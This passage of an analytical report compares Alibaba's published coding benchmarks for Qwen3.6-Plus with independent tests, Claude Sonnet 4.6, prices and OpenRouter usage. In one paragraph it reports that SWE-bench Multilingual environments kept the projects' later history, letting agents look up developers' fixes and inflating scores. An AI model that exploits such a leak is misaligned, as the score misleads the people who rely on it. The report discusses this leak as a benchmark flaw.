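| Interactive pages, functionality | 83.9 (3rd) | 78.7 (9th) |
| Interactive pages, appearance | 79.9 (10th) | 90.3 (5th) |
| Static pages, functionality | 83.4 (6th) | 79.8 (8th) |
| Static pages, appearance | 83.6 (9th) | 89.4 (5th) |

When Qwen3.6-Plus had tools, only the two Claude models made interactive pages that worked better, but nine models made better-looking ones. Without tools, it ranked higher for appearance than for functionality. The tools may explain part of this. A model that can build its project can use the error messages to correct its code, but the tools that Yang and colleagues list don't include a way to look at the finished page. The React test therefore leaves out checking the work against a screenshot, which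 is central to what Alibaba describes as visual coding. But the other models had the same tools, so this doesn't explain why Qwen3.6-Plus ranked so much lower for appearance than for functionality when it had them.

Nine of the 13 models scored higher when writing a single HTML file than when working in a React project. Qwen3.6-Plus was one of the four that did slightly better in React. Its advantage over the open Qwen3.6-27B is mainly in managing projects with many files. It led by 8.0 points in React but only 3.7 in HTML, and the two almost tied on static HTML pages, at 74.7 and 74.3. Someone who wants a simple page could run the smaller model on their own hardware and lose little.

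Yang and colleagues found that graphics and animation were a weak area for every model they tested, although Alibaba had praised Qwen3.6-Plus's 3D scenes and games at launch.

The automatic judge is the main reason for caution. Yang and colleagues asked people to rank the pages that four models, including Qwen3.6-Plus, had made for 132 of the briefs. The people and the automatic judge agreed on which of two pages was better, or that they were equal, 61.6% of the time. Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if they never declared a tie. Agreement was only 52.9% on functionality and 54.6% on appearance.

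Random mistakes by the judge should mostly cancel out over 1,000 briefs, but a consistent preference for one style wouldn't. The totals are more trustworthy than the separate ranks for functionality and appearance because the judge agreed with people less often on those ranks.

Technical failures make the middle of the ranking somewhat uncertain. In the HTML test, 856 of the 13,000 results failed at the installation stage because the checking program timed out. Qwen3.6-Plus finished 0.2 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.5 points ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, so its rank could have been different if these failures were spread unevenly across the models.

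The benchmark also covers only frontend work. A model could get a high score for an online shop without writing the server code that stores accounts or takes payments. None of the 13 models is Baidu's, so Baidu had less to gain from the results than a company that ranks its own models.

### Requests from people at work

Many jobs that people give an agent are smaller and more varied than building a website. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 281 tasks in *REALCLAWBENCH* from real requests to OpenClaw, drawn from 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organization had used the agent at work. For each task, they rebuilt the files the agent would need, rewrote the request to make sense by itself, and wrote a program to check the result. Each of 14 models attempted every task three times in OpenClaw, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt.

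Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 65.8% of attempts successful. Qwen3.6-Plus came ninth with 55.8%. Its rank depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Qwen3.6-Plus | Its rank | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating files | 57 | 61.4% | 3rd | 70.2% |
| Building projects | 49 | 59.2% | 7th | 70.1% |
| Answering questions about data or code | 88 | 56.4% | 10th | 68.6% |
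| Running commands | 24 | 54.2% | 12th | 66.7% |
| Fixing code | 63 | 47.6% | joint last | 61.4% |

The strong result for creating files fits the model's frontend performance, because 25 of those 57 tasks require a browser game or a web page. The weak result for fixing code is more surprising, because Qwen3.6-Plus tied with Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.6-27B lists Gemma 4 31B at 52.0 on SWE-bench Verified, almost 27 points below the 78.8 of Qwen3.6-Plus.

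Part of the explanation is that the two tests reward different things. In one of Lv and colleagues' tasks, a login tool copied a raw error message into its own error report, which could expose users' access tokens. The agent had to pass the message through an existing cleaning function, keep the rest of the login code working, run the tests and print a specified confirmation. Of 44 attempts by various models, 18 passed. An agent could understand the bug and still fail through carelessness. Some made a mostly correct change but forgot the confirmation, and some lost whole functions while rewriting the file.

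Chance probably also affected the results. Qwen3.6-Plus fixed the code in 90 of 189 attempts, and five more successes would have put it level with Claude Opus 4.6. Even the overall score, which is based on 281 tasks, has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so the model's true rank could easily be fifth or twelfth.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came tenth with 55.3%, about four fewer successes out of 843 attempts than Qwen3.6-Plus. Lv and colleagues later built 34 more tasks from newer sessions. On those, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.8% and Qwen3.6-Plus 54.9%, a difference of six successes out of 102 attempts. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is better at this kind of work.

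Qwen3.6-Plus was inconsistent. It solved 67.6% of the 281 tasks at least once in three attempts, almost 12 percentage points above its average success rate. A user who can check the result and try again would succeed more often than that average, but an unsupervised agent gets only one attempt.

The time limit had little effect on the scores. When Lv and colleagues recalculated the results of all the models together, the success rate was 53.3% with a limit of 300 seconds, 55.8% with 600 and 56.2% with 900.

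The researchers removed requests that depended on private services or required a judgement of taste, because a program couldn't check them reliably. The checks also don't measure whether code is easy to maintain. All the requests came from one organization, so developers elsewhere may ask for a different mix of work.

Two other benchmarks that use OpenClaw don't include Qwen3.6-Plus. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus, and Zheng and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash.

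### Upgrading a whole project

The hardest outside test of Alibaba's claim about repository-level engineering is *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents an old version of a real open-source project and asked them to add all the main features of the next version. In the shop example, this would be like adding gift cards, partial refunds and a new delivery system in one job, instead of correcting the total on a receipt.

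The benchmark has 115 such tasks from 17 projects in five programming languages. The developers' own upgrades typically changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files. The instructions describe how each new feature should behave, including function names, default values and errors, but not how to write it. The agent has two hours. Xu and colleagues removed later versions from the project's history and blocked access to its online repository, so the agent couldn't copy the answer.

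Each task has several parts, usually about five, with separate tests and a weight that reflects the part's complexity. Xu and colleagues report two scores:

- The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every part.
- The completion score gives partial credit. For each task, it is the weight of the parts passed divided by the weight of all the parts, and the final score is the average over all tasks.

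If a task has five equally weighted parts and the agent passes four, the task adds 0.8 to the completion total but counts as unresolved.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 models in OpenHands and 11 of them in Terminus 2, the harness that Alibaba used for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Qwen3.6-Plus came ninth in OpenHands and fourth in Terminus 2. These are the results for six of the models, with completion scores as percentages:

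| Model | Resolved, OpenHands | Completion, OpenHands | Resolved, Terminus 2 | Completion, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1 | 69.2 | 38.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2 | 62.7 | 31.3 | 66.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 20.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.2 | 42.4 | 16.5 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3 | 37.8 | 7.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.6 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 33.7 |

In OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus finished 14 of the 115 upgrades but completed more than 40% of the work by weight. A developer who gave it an upgrade of this size would usually get a partly finished version. That can still save time, but someone has to find which parts are missing or broken.

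Its success also varied by field. In OpenHands, it completed 5 of 23 upgrades to infrastructure and developer tools, but only 2 of 36 upgrades to machine learning and data libraries. Opus 4.7 completed 11 of those 36.

Most of the models gained little after their first 200 steps. Qwen3.6-Plus used about 150 on average, so a longer time limit probably would not have changed its score much. The kind of work mattered more. Averaged over the models, agents passed 64% of the parts that involved fixing a bug but only 36% of those that required a new component.

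Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6-Plus did better in Terminus 2 because it handles that harness's format well. Terminus 2 has the model send several commands at once, while OpenHands takes one action per turn. The explanation is plausible, and both the resolved rate and the completion score were higher in Terminus 2. But the model resolved only five more tasks there, with a single attempt at each task. Because there were so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the OpenHands result is about 7% to 19%, which includes the Terminus 2 result.

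The all-or-nothing resolved rate is a fair test of Alibaba's claim that the model can manage a whole job, and the researchers had even split the work into parts in advance. It is strict, though, and real teams rarely request a whole release at once.

### How the results compare with Alibaba's

Alibaba's results were closest to those of Anthropic's models on small repairs. Xu and colleagues list the typical length of a correct solution in several benchmarks, which lets readers compare scores with task size. The Opus 4.6 scores on the first three tests come from tables that Alibaba and Z.ai published.

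| Test | Typical solution, in lines | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 107 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| NL2Repo | 3,000 | 37.9 | 49.8 |
| RoadmapBench, completion | 3,700 | 42.4 | 62.7 |
| RoadmapBench, resolved | 3,700 | 12.2 | 32.2 |

The two models score almost the same on short repairs, but the gap is much larger on large jobs. NL2Repo and the completion score both give credit for partial work, and Qwen3.6-Plus has similar scores on the two. The outside results don't contradict Alibaba's statement that the model "closely matches industry leaders" in code repair, but they show that it doesn't extend to building large features. The tests also differ in their harnesses and programming languages, so task length may not be the only cause of the gap.

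On Lv and colleagues' short tasks, Qwen3.6-Plus beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.7 points. The difference is within the margin of error, but it fits the idea that Opus's advantage is mainly in long jobs.

Qwen3.6-Plus also improved on the previous generation in outside tests, beating Qwen3.5-397B on both measures in both harnesses that Xu and colleagues used. It resolved only three more tasks in one harness and seven more in the other, but its completion score in Terminus 2 was 17 points higher. It also finished ahead of Kimi K2.5 in both harnesses, as it did in Alibaba's table.

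GLM-5.1 beat Qwen3.6-Plus in all three outside benchmarks, usually by a small margin. These results support the order in Z.ai's table, even though Z.ai was ranking its own model. They also count against Alibaba's description of Qwen3.6-Plus as China's most capable model for programming, at least since GLM-5.1's release in April.

The evidence on terminal work is mixed. Alibaba Cloud wrote that the model "excels in complex terminal operations", and its fourth place in Terminus 2 gives that claim some support. Its twelfth place for running commands in OpenClaw counts against the claim, but that result covers only 24 tasks. The model's success rate was also lower in Vats and Golev's harness experiment than in Alibaba's terminal test, but the experiment used different tasks and a much shorter time limit.

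The small open models are also closer to Qwen3.6-Plus in Alibaba's scores than in Baidu's React test. In Alibaba's SWE-bench Verified results, Qwen3.6-27B was 1.6 points behind and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 5.4 behind. In the React test, the gaps were 8.0 and 13.9 points. The scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Alibaba's table doesn't show that the smaller models will do nearly as well on a React project.

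Yang and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.5, so no outside researchers have checked the near tie with it that Alibaba reported in frontend coding. In their tests, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 4.8 points below the newer Opus 4.6 in React and 4.5 below it in HTML.

Zheng and colleagues found a flaw in SWE-bench Multilingual, on which Alibaba reported a score of 73.8 for Qwen3.6-Plus. The test environments still contained the later history of each project, including the developers' fixes, so an agent could look up the answer without going online. When they removed this history and retested eight models, no score rose, and Opus 4.7's fell by 8 points. Alibaba doesn't appear to have said whether it removed the history before its own test, so its reported score may be too high.

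## How its scores compare with Claude Sonnet 4.6

Alibaba doesn't seem to have compared Qwen3.6-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model, which came out about six weeks earlier, on 17 February 2026. In its notes on the launch scores, Alibaba Cloud names only one Claude model as a baseline, the older Opus 4.5. Its press release, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), has no comparison with any Claude model. Qwen still used Opus 4.5 as the Claude baseline in its model card for Qwen3.6-27B, published later in April.

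No major news outlet seems to have compared the two models either. On launch day, Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) placed the model near Opus 4.5.

The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 comes from websites that collect published scores. LLM Stats' *Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs Qwen3.6 Plus* (2026), dated 17 April, put seven pairs of scores side by side. Qwen3.6-Plus was ahead on five, so the site concluded that it had "notably better performance in the majority of benchmarks". These four pairs have the most to do with coding, tools and images:

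| Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 79.6 | −0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.6 | 59.1 | +2.5 |
| MCP-Atlas | 74.1 | 61.3 | +12.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 78.8 | 75.6 | +3.2 |

All four Sonnet scores are in the system card, the document on abilities and safety that Anthropic published for the model. The Qwen scores are harder to confirm because Alibaba published them as images. The first three match Wanda's copy in *Qwen3.6-Plus API*, a post for the software company Apidog. The MMMU-Pro score is less certain because its only source is LLM Stats.

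MCP-Atlas tests how well a model uses outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model has to find the right tools, call them in a sensible order, handle errors and combine the results into an answer. MMMU-Pro consists of college-level questions about images, with ten possible answers each. In some, the question itself is part of the image. A high score suggests that a model can read a diagram or a screenshot accurately, but the test doesn't involve writing code.

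LLM Stats compared the two models by counting wins, which gives a poor picture of them. One of Qwen's five wins is on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 90.4 to 89.9. Anthropic used 198 questions for that test, so the lead amounts to one question. Sonnet's biggest win, by 49.0 to 28.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, is probably inflated, because Sonnet used tools and Qwen appears not to have. Without tools, Sonnet scored 33.2. LLM Stats also listed a "larger context window" of 200,000 tokens as an advantage for Sonnet, because its entry for Qwen's million-token window was blank.

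### Differences in the set-ups

The two companies ran their own tests, and they had the same harness for certain in only one of the four:

| Test | Alibaba's set-up | Anthropic's set-up | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Internal harness; number of runs and reasoning effort not stated | Harness not described; 10 or 25 runs, maximum effort | Roughly |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus-2, 5 runs, 3 hours per task | Terminus-2, 5 runs, the benchmark's own time limits, no extended reasoning | Roughly, but the time limit favours Qwen |
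| MCP-Atlas | Public tasks only, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Maximum effort; task subset and judge not stated | No |
| MMMU-Pro | Not stated | 5 runs, maximum effort, with a tool for cropping images | Not at 75.6, and only roughly at 74.5 |

For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 25 in another, though this makes little difference to the score. When Anthropic prompted Sonnet to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests first, its score rose from 79.6 to 80.2, a gain almost as large as the gap between the two models.

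Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the closest match, but Alibaba's longer time limit and fixed allowance of 32 processors could have helped Qwen. Anthropic guaranteed each task only the processors and memory the benchmark specifies, and let it use up to three times that amount. Sonnet also worked without extended reasoning. This probably didn't lower its score much, because an outside tester that normally runs Sonnet at maximum effort got almost the same score.

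The 12.8-point lead on MCP-Atlas is mostly a product of the set-ups. Opus 4.5 shows this, because it appears in both companies' tables. It scored 71.8 in Alibaba's and 62.3 in Anthropic's, a difference of 9.5 points for the same model. A rough correction is possible by measuring each model against Opus 4.5:

- In Alibaba's table, Qwen3.6-Plus is 2.3 points above Opus 4.5.
- In Anthropic's table, Sonnet 4.6 is 1.0 point below Opus 4.5.

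Together these put Qwen about 3.3 points ahead of Sonnet. The estimate assumes that Alibaba's set-up would raise both Claude models' scores by the same amount, which nobody has checked. Reasoning effort alone could account for a gap of that size. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.5 on MCP-Atlas at maximum effort and 62.7 at the lower "high" setting, so maximum effort may also have lowered Sonnet's score.

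For MMMU-Pro, LLM Stats used Sonnet 4.6's score with a cropping tool, which lets the model enlarge part of an image. Without the tool, Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.5. If Qwen was also tested without one, its lead is 4.3 points instead of 3.2. However, changes to prompts and grading can shift scores on this test by about as much. Anthropic changed both for Sonnet 4.6 and retested the older Sonnet 4.5, whose score without tools rose from 63.4 to 67.5.

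### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, so a model's score depends partly on which tasks the designers chose. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary across samples of the same size. For a score p on n tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

On SWE-bench Verified, with scores of about 79%:

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

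The gap of 0.8 points is four tasks out of 500. Each score has an error of 1.8 points, so the error on the difference is about 2.6 points (1.8 × √2), and a gap would have to be about 5 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard. Task-by-task results would allow a more exact calculation, but neither company seems to have released them.

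Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the error is much larger:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 89) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points

Qwen's 2.5-point lead amounts to about two of the test's 89 tasks. The 5.2-point error margin is for a single run. Both companies averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of luck on each task but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, publishes similar error margins. Its *Qwen 3.5 Plus* lists margins of 2.04 points on SWE-bench and 5.25 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for Qwen3.6-Plus's predecessor.

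Neither pair of coding scores therefore shows that one model is better. Both pairs are consistent with a tie or with a lead of a few points for either model.

### Results from a single tester

Vals AI has run both models on the same benchmarks, which removes many of the differences between the two companies' methods. These scores are from Vals AI's *Qwen 3.6 Plus* (2026) and Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026):

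| Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 ± 2.0 | 77.4 ± 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.2 ± 1.6 | 57.3 ± 0.7 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 25.6 ± 3.9 | 51.5 ± 4.6 |
| MMMU | 84.2 ± 0.9 | 83.6 ± 0.9 |

Sonnet scores higher on all three coding tests, including the terminal test, although Qwen leads on that test in the companies' own scores. Qwen's small lead on MMMU, the older version of MMMU-Pro, is within the margin of error.

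The SWE-bench margins equal one standard error, so they are narrower than the 95% intervals that many researchers use. With 95% intervals, the four-point gap on SWE-bench Verified could still be due to chance. The similar gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is less likely to be due to chance, though the small margins there probably reflect only variation between repeated runs, not the choice of tasks.

Both models scored lower on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's test than their makers reported, Qwen3.6-Plus by 5.4 points and Sonnet by 2.2. Alibaba's internal harness may suit its model better than the one Vals AI used. The archived leaderboard, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists mini-SWE-agent as the harness for the leading models, so these two probably ran in it as well. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Vals AI set Sonnet to maximum effort and ran Qwen at a different sampling temperature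 than Alibaba had.

Outside testers also disagree. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Sonnet scored 59.6 in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) but 53 in Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. That difference of more than six points is over twice the gap between Qwen's and Sonnet's published scores.

Sonnet scored twice as high as Qwen3.6-Plus on Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether a model can build a working web application. This is the only one of the four tests where the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The gap fits results from Z.ai and from Xu and colleagues, in which Qwen3.6-Plus nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro but fell well behind when it had to build or upgrade a whole project. On the shorter and more varied requests in Lv and colleagues' benchmark, the difference between Qwen3.6-Plus and Sonnet could be due to chance.

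Models with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified can differ widely on longer work such as building applications. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 scored 2 points lower than Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but 30.7 points higher on Vibe Code Bench and 17.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Building web projects with feedback

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, in a single harness, of Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus, the predecessor of Qwen3.6-Plus. Models built 50 web projects from deliberately vague requests, such as a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts, without seeing the full requirements. After each of three rounds, an agent tried out the site in a browser, and a second model turned the failures into written feedback of the kind a customer might give.

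In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 completed 46% of the projects and Qwen3.5-Plus 24%, or 23 projects against 12. A project counts as complete only if it passes every check. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of checks that each model passed, with harder checks counting for more:

| Checks passed, % | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements, one round | 68.1 | 54.8 | 13.3 |
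| Vague request, round 1 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 14.4 |
| Vague request, round 2 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 22.0 |
| Vague request, round 3 | 89.4 | 70.1 | 19.3 |

Qwen3.5-Plus was already behind in the first round, when it built its sites, and the gap widened after feedback because it was also worse at repairing them. In the second round, it fixed 44% of the tasks it had failed in the first, compared with 62% for GLM-5. Sonnet completed every project when Wang and colleagues gave it eight rounds.

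With 50 projects and one attempt at each, the difference in the share of projects completed has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 percentage points. Sonnet's lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. GPT-5.4 acted as both the tester and the customer. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 93% of the checks in a sample that included Sonnet's projects but none of Qwen's. None of the projects involved server code, real-time collaboration or 3D graphics.

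Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Sonnet, so using Claude Code as the harness might have helped Sonnet. But it doesn't seem to have lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's score, because that model completed 24% of the projects in both Claude Code and OpenHands. The researchers didn't test Sonnet in OpenHands because the full set of runs would have exceeded their budget.

None of these scores is for Qwen3.6-Plus, which would probably do better than its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus. When Vals AI tested it on Vibe Code Bench in April, it scored 25.9, against 15.7 for Qwen3.5-Plus. A similar 10-point gain on Asuka-Bench would mean about 17 completed projects out of 50, still fewer than Sonnet's 23, though with so few projects the difference could be chance. The Asuka-Bench results make it less likely that Qwen3.6-Plus equals Sonnet at this kind of work, but they can't show how far behind it is.

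### Prices and context limits

The two models differ most clearly in price. Anthropic's launch announcement lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at prices starting at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Qwen3.6-Plus cost $0.50 and $3 outside mainland China, so Sonnet was six times as expensive for input and five times for output.

Without caching, the 40-call session described earlier costs $1.30 with Qwen3.6-Plus. With Sonnet, its 2.36 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens would cost:

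2.36 × $3 + 0.04 × $15 = $7.68

If both models use a similar number of tokens per attempt, a developer could run Qwen almost six times for the price of one Sonnet session. Qwen would still cost about a third as much if it needed twice as many attempts to finish a job. This leaves out the time spent identifying failed attempts, which can easily cost more than the tokens.

Qwen's price advantage shrinks on very long inputs. Above 256,000 tokens, Alibaba's surcharge raises its Singapore prices to about $2 for input and $6 for output. Sonnet's starting prices are only 1.5 times as high for input and 2.5 times as high for output.

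Qwen had a clearer advantage in context length at launch. It accepted about a million tokens by default, while Sonnet accepted 200,000 as standard and a million only in beta. By 22 November, Roboflow's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs Qwen3.6 Plus* (2026) listed a million tokens for both. It also listed a lower input price for Qwen, $0.33, while Sonnet's was still $3.

Anthropic, unlike Alibaba, published results for inputs close to the full million tokens. In one test, Sonnet had to find a particular passage among eight similar ones. It scored 90.3 on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 65.8 on inputs of 524,000 to about a million. Some of the longest inputs were too big for customers to send. On the 29 problems that fit, it scored 77.8. Sonnet gets less reliable as inputs get longer. Qwen3.6-Plus may too, but without a similar test nobody can tell which model makes better use of a million tokens.

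### A ranking that changed within months

Vals AI combines several of its benchmarks into one score, the Vals Index. Sonnet 4.6 entered the index in first place on 17 February. Qwen3.6-Plus entered on 10 April in 17th place with 58.8%, slightly behind its predecessor, which was 14th with 59.1%.

On 30 June, Claude Sonnet 5 came third with 68.6%, and Sonnet 4.6, the leader in February, scored 60.1%. Vals AI's latest scores are 59.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50.6% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen's score has fallen by eight points since April, although Alibaba still describes the model it sells as equivalent to the April version. Vals AI has presumably replaced some of the tests in the index with harder ones, so the April and current figures aren't comparable. The current nine-point gap is the better measure of the difference between the two models.

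Both models are now well behind the leaders. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified list, Sonnet 4.6 ranks 35th of 88 models and Qwen3.6-Plus ranks 52nd. The top score was 97% when Vals AI last updated the list in September, before archiving it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sonnet 4.6 ranks 45th of 75 and Qwen3.6-Plus ranks 55th. The leader in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) scored 87.6% in October, more than 30 points above either of them.

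## User votes, usage figures and developers' reports

Controlled tests can miss things that matter to people who use a model everyday, such as whether they like the web pages it builds or find it worth the price. Votes and usage figures reflect some of this, but nobody controls what users ask for or what they pay.

### Votes on finished pages

Code Arena is a public website where people compare web pages and apps that different models have built. On 20 April 2026, the company that runs it, Arena (2026), announced that Qwen3.6-Plus was in seventh place, with a rating of 1476.

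Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes how voting worked in WebDev Arena, the earlier version of the site. A user asks for a website, two anonymous models each build one, and the user picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Ratings depend on which models take part, so the 1476 is not comparable with the 1501.7 that Alibaba reported on its own QwenWebBench.

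The rating was 16 points higher than that of the preview version, released three days before the launch. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the final version would beat the preview about 52% of the time. Arena gave no margin of error or number of votes in its announcement. If both versions faced opponents of about their own strength, each would need roughly 3,600 votes before a 16-point gain was clearly distinguishable from chance.

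Ranks on the site also change quickly. A China News Service report from early April, Eastmoney's *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026), put Alibaba second among AI labs for coding because of the preview. Two weeks later, Arena announced that the improved score had moved Alibaba up to third, so another lab had presumably overtaken it in between. Jungco (2026) reported in *Alibaba's Qwen Beats OpenAI, Google in AI Coding Rank* that by 28 May the newer Qwen3.7-Max was fourth on Code Arena's web development list.

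Voters reward a page that looks good and does what they asked, at least for as long as they try it. They wrote the request, so they have a better idea of what it meant than an automatic judge does. The site also shows voters faulty apps, so a model that often produces broken pages should lose votes.

Voters are unlikely to find every fault. A sign-up page that shows a success message without creating an account could easily win. Voters also have little reason to read the code, so a page doesn't lose votes for being hard to maintain. The votes don't cover repairs to existing repositories, and a single rating doesn't show how well the model handles requests that start from a screenshot.

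Within those limits, the votes agree with the controlled tests of frontend work. Qwen3.6-Plus also came seventh in Cookie-Bench, though against different models. It came only 36th in the Text Arena, where people vote on ordinary written answers. It was therefore relatively stronger in coding, as Alibaba had said, although the two vote rankings don't include the same models.

Design Arena, another voting site, rates the model separately for different kinds of work. OpenRouter lists these ratings as 1233 for websites, 1220 for interface components, 1200 for games, 1183 for 3D and 1152 for SVG drawings. Alibaba praised the model's 3D scenes and games at launch, but its ratings in those categories are lower than for websites and interface components. Each category has its own contests, so a lower rating may partly reflect stronger opponents.

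### The record on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies and publishes how many tokens each model processes. On 4 April, two days after its release, Qwen3.6-Plus topped the daily ranking with more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a record for a single model on the platform, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026).

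Qwen3.6-Plus was free on OpenRouter, so China News Service's description of the ranking as a count of tokens that developers pay for with real money was wrong for this model. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* (2026) lists a price of $0 for both input and output, and the preview had been free since 30 March, according to OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)* (2026). Users of the free versions gave up some privacy in return, as OpenRouter warned that their prompts and the model's answers could be used to improve it.

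At the price OpenRouter later charged, and without caching, the record day's tokens would have cost about $490,000. Use fell sharply once people had to pay:

| Version on OpenRouter | Input price per million tokens | Tokens in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free, 30 March to 5 April | $0 | 4.6 trillion |
| Free, seven days ending slightly later | $0 | 6.27 trillion |
| Paid, higher of two later figures | $0.325 | 383 billion |
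| Paid, lower of two later figures | $0.325 | 277 billion |

The paid figures, both from OpenRouter model pages, are 94% and 96% below the free peak, even though the paid price included a 35% discount. Price probably explains most of the fall, but newer models that Alibaba and its competitors released that spring may also have contributed.

In the week when the free Qwen model processed 6.27 trillion tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed 1.04 trillion, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). Sonnet's total was nearly three times the higher of the paid Qwen model's two figures, although its list price is about nine times Qwen's.

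CodeSOTA's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a snapshot from 14 April, similarly concluded that token traffic across the whole platform was following price instead of quality. It also found Qwen3.6-Plus in use in 27 of the 30 apps it tracked. The model had evidently spread well beyond a few heavy users, but it was free, so an app's users could easily try it.

### Which applications sent the traffic

OpenRouter's app ranking from around the time of the record combines traffic to all models and includes only apps that opt in to tracking. OpenClaw came first with 613 billion tokens, followed by Claude Code with 223 billion, Kilo Code with 186 billion, Hermes Agent with 157 billion and Cline with 52 billion. All five are agents, so agents probably produced much of the record too, but the ranking doesn't show how much of their traffic went to Qwen3.6-Plus.

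A later list from OpenRouter covers this model alone, after the free period:

| App | Tokens sent to Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 12.3 billion |
| Hermes Agent | 9.5 billion |
| Claude Code | 1.5 billion |
| Zoo Code | 1.1 billion |
| Clinia AI | 0.7 billion |

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent account for 87% of the total for these five. Both are general assistants that handle files, messages and web browsing as well as code, so much of the model's paid use on OpenRouter may have had little to do with programming. These figures exclude developers who use Alibaba's own service directly, and they may use the model differently.

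### What a token count measures

OpenRouter cautions that none of its usage rankings "measures users or spend" and that a high total doesn't make a model the best for a task. A token count shows how much text people put through a model at a given price. A failed job counts the same as a successful one, and an agent that gets stuck in a loop adds more tokens than one that finishes quickly.

Agents also inflate the token count by resending their history with every call. On one busy day, the free version processed 801 billion input tokens and produced about 14 billion output tokens, nearly two thirds of which were reasoning. Input made up 98% of the total, the same share as in the 40-call session described earlier. That session adds 2.4 million tokens to the count, although its history never exceeds 98,000 tokens.

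If all the traffic had come from sessions like that one, the record day would amount to about 580,000 sessions, which is still a lot of use but far less striking than 1.4 trillion tokens. The developer kristopolous wrote on Hacker News (2026), a discussion site for programmers, that the thousand free daily requests in Qwen Code came to about 300 million tokens. At that rate, fewer than 5,000 people would produce 1.4 trillion tokens in a day.

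The price customers later paid also shows how much of the input was repeated. OpenRouter's list price is $0.325 per million input tokens, or $0.0325 for text already in the server's cache. Customers paid $0.175 on average, as they would if about half of their input came from the cache. The share of repeated text could be higher, because caching doesn't work in every tool and cached text expires.

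The record was set on OpenRouter, which was a small part of the market. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported in *State of AI* that all the models on OpenRouter together were processing just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's own service averaged about 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter's traffic has also grown quickly. In November 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 7.19 trillion tokens there in one day, about five times the record.

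### Developers' experiences

The launch discussion on Hacker News, from 2 and 3 April, includes several first-hand reports of trouble. The authors use pseudonyms and give few details, so these are examples of what can go wrong, and they don't show how often it does:

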